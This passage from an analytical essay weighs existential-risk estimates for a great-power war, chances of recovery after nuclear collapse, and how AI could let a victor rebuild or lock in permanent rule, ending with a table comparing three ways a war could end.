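Ord points out that people built civilisations independently at least seven times, which is a good reason to expect survivors to do it again. He still counts a collapse without recovery as an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, is more doubtful about recovery and argues that a global collapse could become an existential catastrophe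 even if some people survived, because they might never recover or might build a worse civilisation.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because every collapse in the historical record was regional. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern empire lasted almost another thousand years, and Arab and Byzantine scholars preserved much of Rome's learning. A global collapse would leave no intact neighbours to do the same. Recovery still seems more likely than not if several million people survive in places where they can farm. But it could take centuries, and any plans their ancestors had for a post-war society would have little influence on the people who rebuilt.

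### How Clare estimates the existential risk from war

Clare estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that a war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. The range is wide because he used two very different methods.

One method extends Braumoeller's model of battle deaths to wars large enough to kill everyone. This gives each war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5% over a century with fifty wars. Clare thinks this is too high, because it extrapolates from the data to a war more than a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War. Leaders would also have strong reasons to stop before killing everyone. But the model leaves out civilian deaths, which biases the estimate downward.

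The other method adds up the risks from particular weapons. Clare starts with an estimate that nuclear weapons have a 0.01% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and attributes half of that, 0.005%, to major wars. He then assumes the same risk for each of biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war. The total is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

Clare therefore puts the chance of an extinction-level war at between 0.025% and 1%. He doubles both ends to allow for wars that would do lasting damage without killing everyone, such as one that left a tyranny ruling the world. He admits that the doubling is a guess. The weapon-by-weapon total is little more than a guess too, since he had no separate evidence for most of the items. The range is mainly useful for showing that a great-power war is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, but that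 the chance is far too high to ignore.

Clare's earlier estimate, from 2022, was 1% to 2% by 2100, with more than 99% of it coming from weapons not yet invented. He put the chance that a great-power war would lead to lock-in, in which the winner's system of government became permanent, at 1 in 10,000. He calculated this by multiplying a 1% chance that a totalitarian state would take over the world by a 1% chance that its rule would be permanent. With advanced AI, both 1% estimates could be too low.

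### Why AI could help rebuild and also help to rule

AI could greatly speed up reconstruction. It could design repairs, plan food distribution, find crops that tolerate cold and advise a village that had lost its doctor. A small model that runs on a laptop could preserve much practical knowledge. But the most capable systems need data centres, steady electricity and new chips every few years. A large nuclear exchange would destroy many of the data centres and break the chip supply chain, so these systems might be unavailable in the places that most needed them.

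If one country won quickly with the help of AI, its data centres would probably survive, and it could rebuild its enemy's economy faster than the United States rebuilt Japan's. It would also have less need to win the support of the people it governed.

Rulers have always depended on many helpers. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for about 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that rate, policing the whole world would take about 45 million officers, all of whom would have to stay loyal. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces there did not shoot. AI systems could read messages, watch cameras and control armed drones without ever refusing an order or having relatives among the protesters.

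AI could also weaken a winner's reasons for restraint abroad. In Ikenberry's account, a winner shares power because it expects to become weaker, and after 1945 the United States also needed allies against the Soviet Union. A country with a decisive strategic advantage in AI might expect to keep its lead and face no serious rival. It could still choose to share power, but it would lose little by refusing.

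#### How long a lock-in could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in AGI and Lock-In (2022) that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies and his successors quarrel or change course. An AI system need not die, and its owners could store exact copies of it in many places. If one copy began to interpret its goals differently, the others could compare it with the original and correct it. An institution that ran on such systems could therefore enforce a constitution long after its writers had died.

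Finnveden and his co-authors describe what would be possible if AGI works and its makers can give it the goals they intend. They do not claim that anyone will create such an institution. The institution would also need enough power to defeat every challenger, which it might get from a victory or from an agreement among most of the world's strongest states.

There are good reasons to doubt that a victor would manage it. Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal, and a government rushing to win a war would be especially likely to get this wrong. The winners might also disagree about what to preserve. People or AI systems would have to reinterpret a postwar constitution for situations its founders had not imagined, and the reinterpretations could slowly change it. Finnveden's team can answer that an AI could simulate what the founders would have wanted,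 but if the founders disagreed, their simulations presumably would too.

A lock-in could also preserve something good, such as a ban on nuclear weapons or protection for minorities. But people might be wrong about what is good, and a lock-in would make their mistake permanent. If the winners of a war in 1800 had made their values permanent, slavery might still be legal across much of the world.

The weakest number in Clare's 2022 calculation is the 1% chance that a totalitarian victor's rule would be permanent. If AI raised that chance to 50% and the chance of such a takeover stayed at 1%, the risk of lock-in after a great-power war would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. In his later profile, Clare worries that an authoritarian victor could use digital surveillance to entrench its power across the world. Even a lock-in of fifty years could prevent a reset, because a government that could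 rule without consent for that long would outlast most of the people who had hoped for reform.

### Three ways the war could end

The conditions for reorganisation differ so much between kinds of war that asking about "the next world war" in general makes little sense.

| | Limited conventional war | Large nuclear exchange | Quick victory by an AI leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power of ordinary people | Some, if the war is long and needs many soldiers and workers | Little, because food is scarcer than labour | Little, if machines do the fighting and the work |
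| Outside help | Available from countries that stayed out | Very little if there is much soot | The victor could provide it |
| Government afterwards | Probably the same on both sides | Whatever authorities survive | Whatever the victor allows |
| Skills and records | Mostly intact | Badly damaged | Mostly intact |
| Most plausible result | Some reforms | Slow recovery, or none in places | Generous rebuilding or lock-in |

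A large nuclear exchange is the kind of war least likely to lead to anything like the reorganisation after 1945. Bauer and his co-authors found close cooperation in places that had been through civil wars, and survivors of a nuclear war might also cooperate and share what food they had. But a welfare state also needs tax offices, hospitals and a surplus to distribute. The National Academies warn that governments might restrict civil liberties after a nuclear war. If the food shortage lasted a long time, emergency rule could too.

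If the country leading in AI won quickly, an economic reset would be quite plausible. The buildings and engineers would still be there, and AI might produce enough wealth to make everyone better off. A political reset would depend almost entirely on the victor. The American occupation gave Japan a democratic constitution, but it needed Japanese officials to carry out its orders and Japanese voters to accept them. A victor that needed neither might still allow free elections out of principle. But its own citizens would have to insist on them, and they too would have less power over a government that no longer depended on their work or willingness to fight.

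A limited conventional war seems the most likely kind to let people win reforms through their own bargaining power, provided it lasted long enough for the government to need their help. The government might have to raise taxes on the rich to pay for the war, and soldiers could ask for something in return for fighting. A war over Taiwan that ended within weeks would probably change much less. Neither side would occupy the other, so neither could impose reforms like those in occupied Japan, and the loser might spend the next decade rearming, as Germany did in the 1930s.

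A war might frighten the two sides into agreeing on new rules for nuclear weapons and AI, but a crisis short of war could do the same. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests.
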